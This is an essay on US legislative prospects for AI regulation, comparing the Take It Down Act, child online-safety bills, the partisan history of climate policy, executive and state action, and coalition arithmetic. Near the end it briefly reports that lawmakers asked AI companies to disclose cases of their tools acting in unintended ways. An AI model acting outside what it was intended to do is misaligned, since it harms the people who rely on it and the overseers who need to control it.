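The Take It Down Act, which the House passed by 409 votes to 2, needed two attempts. The Senate approved it in December 2024, but the House did not vote before that Congress ended, so the sponsors had to reintroduce it. In 2025 Melania Trump campaigned for it, so House Republicans had little reason to fear a conflict with the president. Both chambers also passed the same text, so they had no differences to negotiate.

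The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, 24 more than needed to override a veto. The House never voted on it, and it expired with that Congress. In June 2026 the House passed its own children's safety bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) explains that the KIDS Act would require online platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms, while the Senate bill would impose a tougher "duty of care".

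Richard Blumenthal, one of the main supporters of the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, had called a revised House version "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). A Senate committee unanimously approved the Senate bill on 5 August, but lawmakers still had to settle the differences with the House (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). They do not appear to have done so by early December, more than two years after the 91–3 vote.

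The Take It Down Act bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a victim's request. The Kids Online Safety Act would require companies to design their products to prevent harms such as depression and eating disorders. Almost everyone wants to protect children from these harms, but people disagree about how much companies should have to do and whether the rules would restrict free speech.

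Most bills on catastrophic AI risk resemble the Kids Online Safety Act because they would place continuing duties on powerful companies, and members disagree about how demanding those duties should be. The senators negotiating with Cruz considered a duty of care. A narrow bill, such as the one on incident reporting, is more like the Take It Down Act and may be easier to pass.

The KIDS Act also offers some hope for a compromise on state laws. A House committee approved an early version on a party-line vote in March. Brett Guthrie, its Republican chair, then agreed with the senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, that states could keep stricter rules, and the revised bill won more than two thirds of the votes cast. Guthrie and Pallone changed several other provisions at the same time, so the concession on state laws may not have been decisive, but it shows that Republican leaders can accept one.

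### How concern about climate change became partisan

Early agreement between the parties may not last. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect. Four years later the Senate approved the United Nations' climate convention with support from both parties.

In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 to oppose the next climate treaty unless it included commitments from developing countries and avoided serious harm to the American economy. Similarly, members of Congress who want an AI treaty and members who want no limits on AI could all support a resolution saying that the United States should not slow down unless China does. Despite its broad support, such a resolution would suggest that regulation was less likely.

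As late as 2008, the Republican candidate for president, John McCain, supported a national limit on greenhouse gas emissions. The House passed such a limit in 2009 by 219 votes to 212, but only eight Republicans voted for it, and the Senate never voted on the bill. Congress passed its largest climate law in 2022 without any Republican votes, using a budget procedure that opponents cannot filibuster.

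Part of the explanation is that specific limits imposed costs, especially on places that depended on coal and oil. The same could happen with AI. Republican members already favour data centres much more than Democrats do, and a law that slowed AI development would affect the companies building them.

But polarization is not inevitable. In 1988 the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, by 83 votes to 0, and the government later phased out the ozone-depleting chemicals. Relatively few companies made them, and substitutes were becoming available. Frontier AI is also built by only a few companies, but it is much harder to replace with something safer.

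### Regulation without a new law

The government can also regulate AI without waiting for Congress. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before companies release them widely. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported in September that officials had shared only an outline with a few companies. More than two dozen advocates asked for the details, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get them.

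Hawley thought the administration was already doing some of the testing his bill would require. He told reporters he was glad, but wanted "to put a little more process around it" to make sure the testing continued. A president can end a voluntary programme much more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

Executive action could also make a law less likely. In the 0 to 100 example, current policy was at 10 and the veto pivot at 20, so a bill could go as high as 30. If the White House's own rules moved current policy to 18, that senator would accept nothing stricter than 22. AI companies would face more regulation than before, but a strict law would be harder to pass.

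States can act too. California recently enacted a law under which a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. Another law will create a register of AI auditors by 2029. Companies cannot easily build a separate model for California, so these laws may affect the whole country unless Congress overrides them.

The new committee chairs will also be able to investigate companies without passing a bill. In October Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to report cases in which their AI tools had acted in unintended ways. From January, Democrats can use subpoenas if the companies refuse. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues for a committee of both chambers to address the danger of AI systems automating AI research. The House and Senate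 could create it without the president's approval by passing a concurrent resolution.

### What the party numbers can predict

A list with members of both parties helps show how politically risky it is to speak out. After more than a dozen Republicans told reporters in September that they took the danger seriously, the next one to do so was less likely to look disloyal. It can also help identify possible coalitions. For example, a Democrat seeking Republican votes for strict federal rules could start with the Utah members of the caucus and offer not to override their state's laws.

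The numbers are much less useful for predicting what a law would contain. Cruz and Cantwell both want Congress to act on frontier AI, but they disagree about state laws and how closely the government should supervise companies. The numbers also do not predict when a law would pass or take effect, because a bill can wait years for a vote and its main measures may start long after it passes, as those in the SAFE AI Act would.

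How strict a law is depends on the pivotal members and the president, and its enforcement depends on people who may not be in Congress. Several of the current bills would let the commerce secretary or another official stop a dangerous model. Even if large majorities of both parties passed one of these bills, a secretary who thought the danger was a hoax could decline to use that power.
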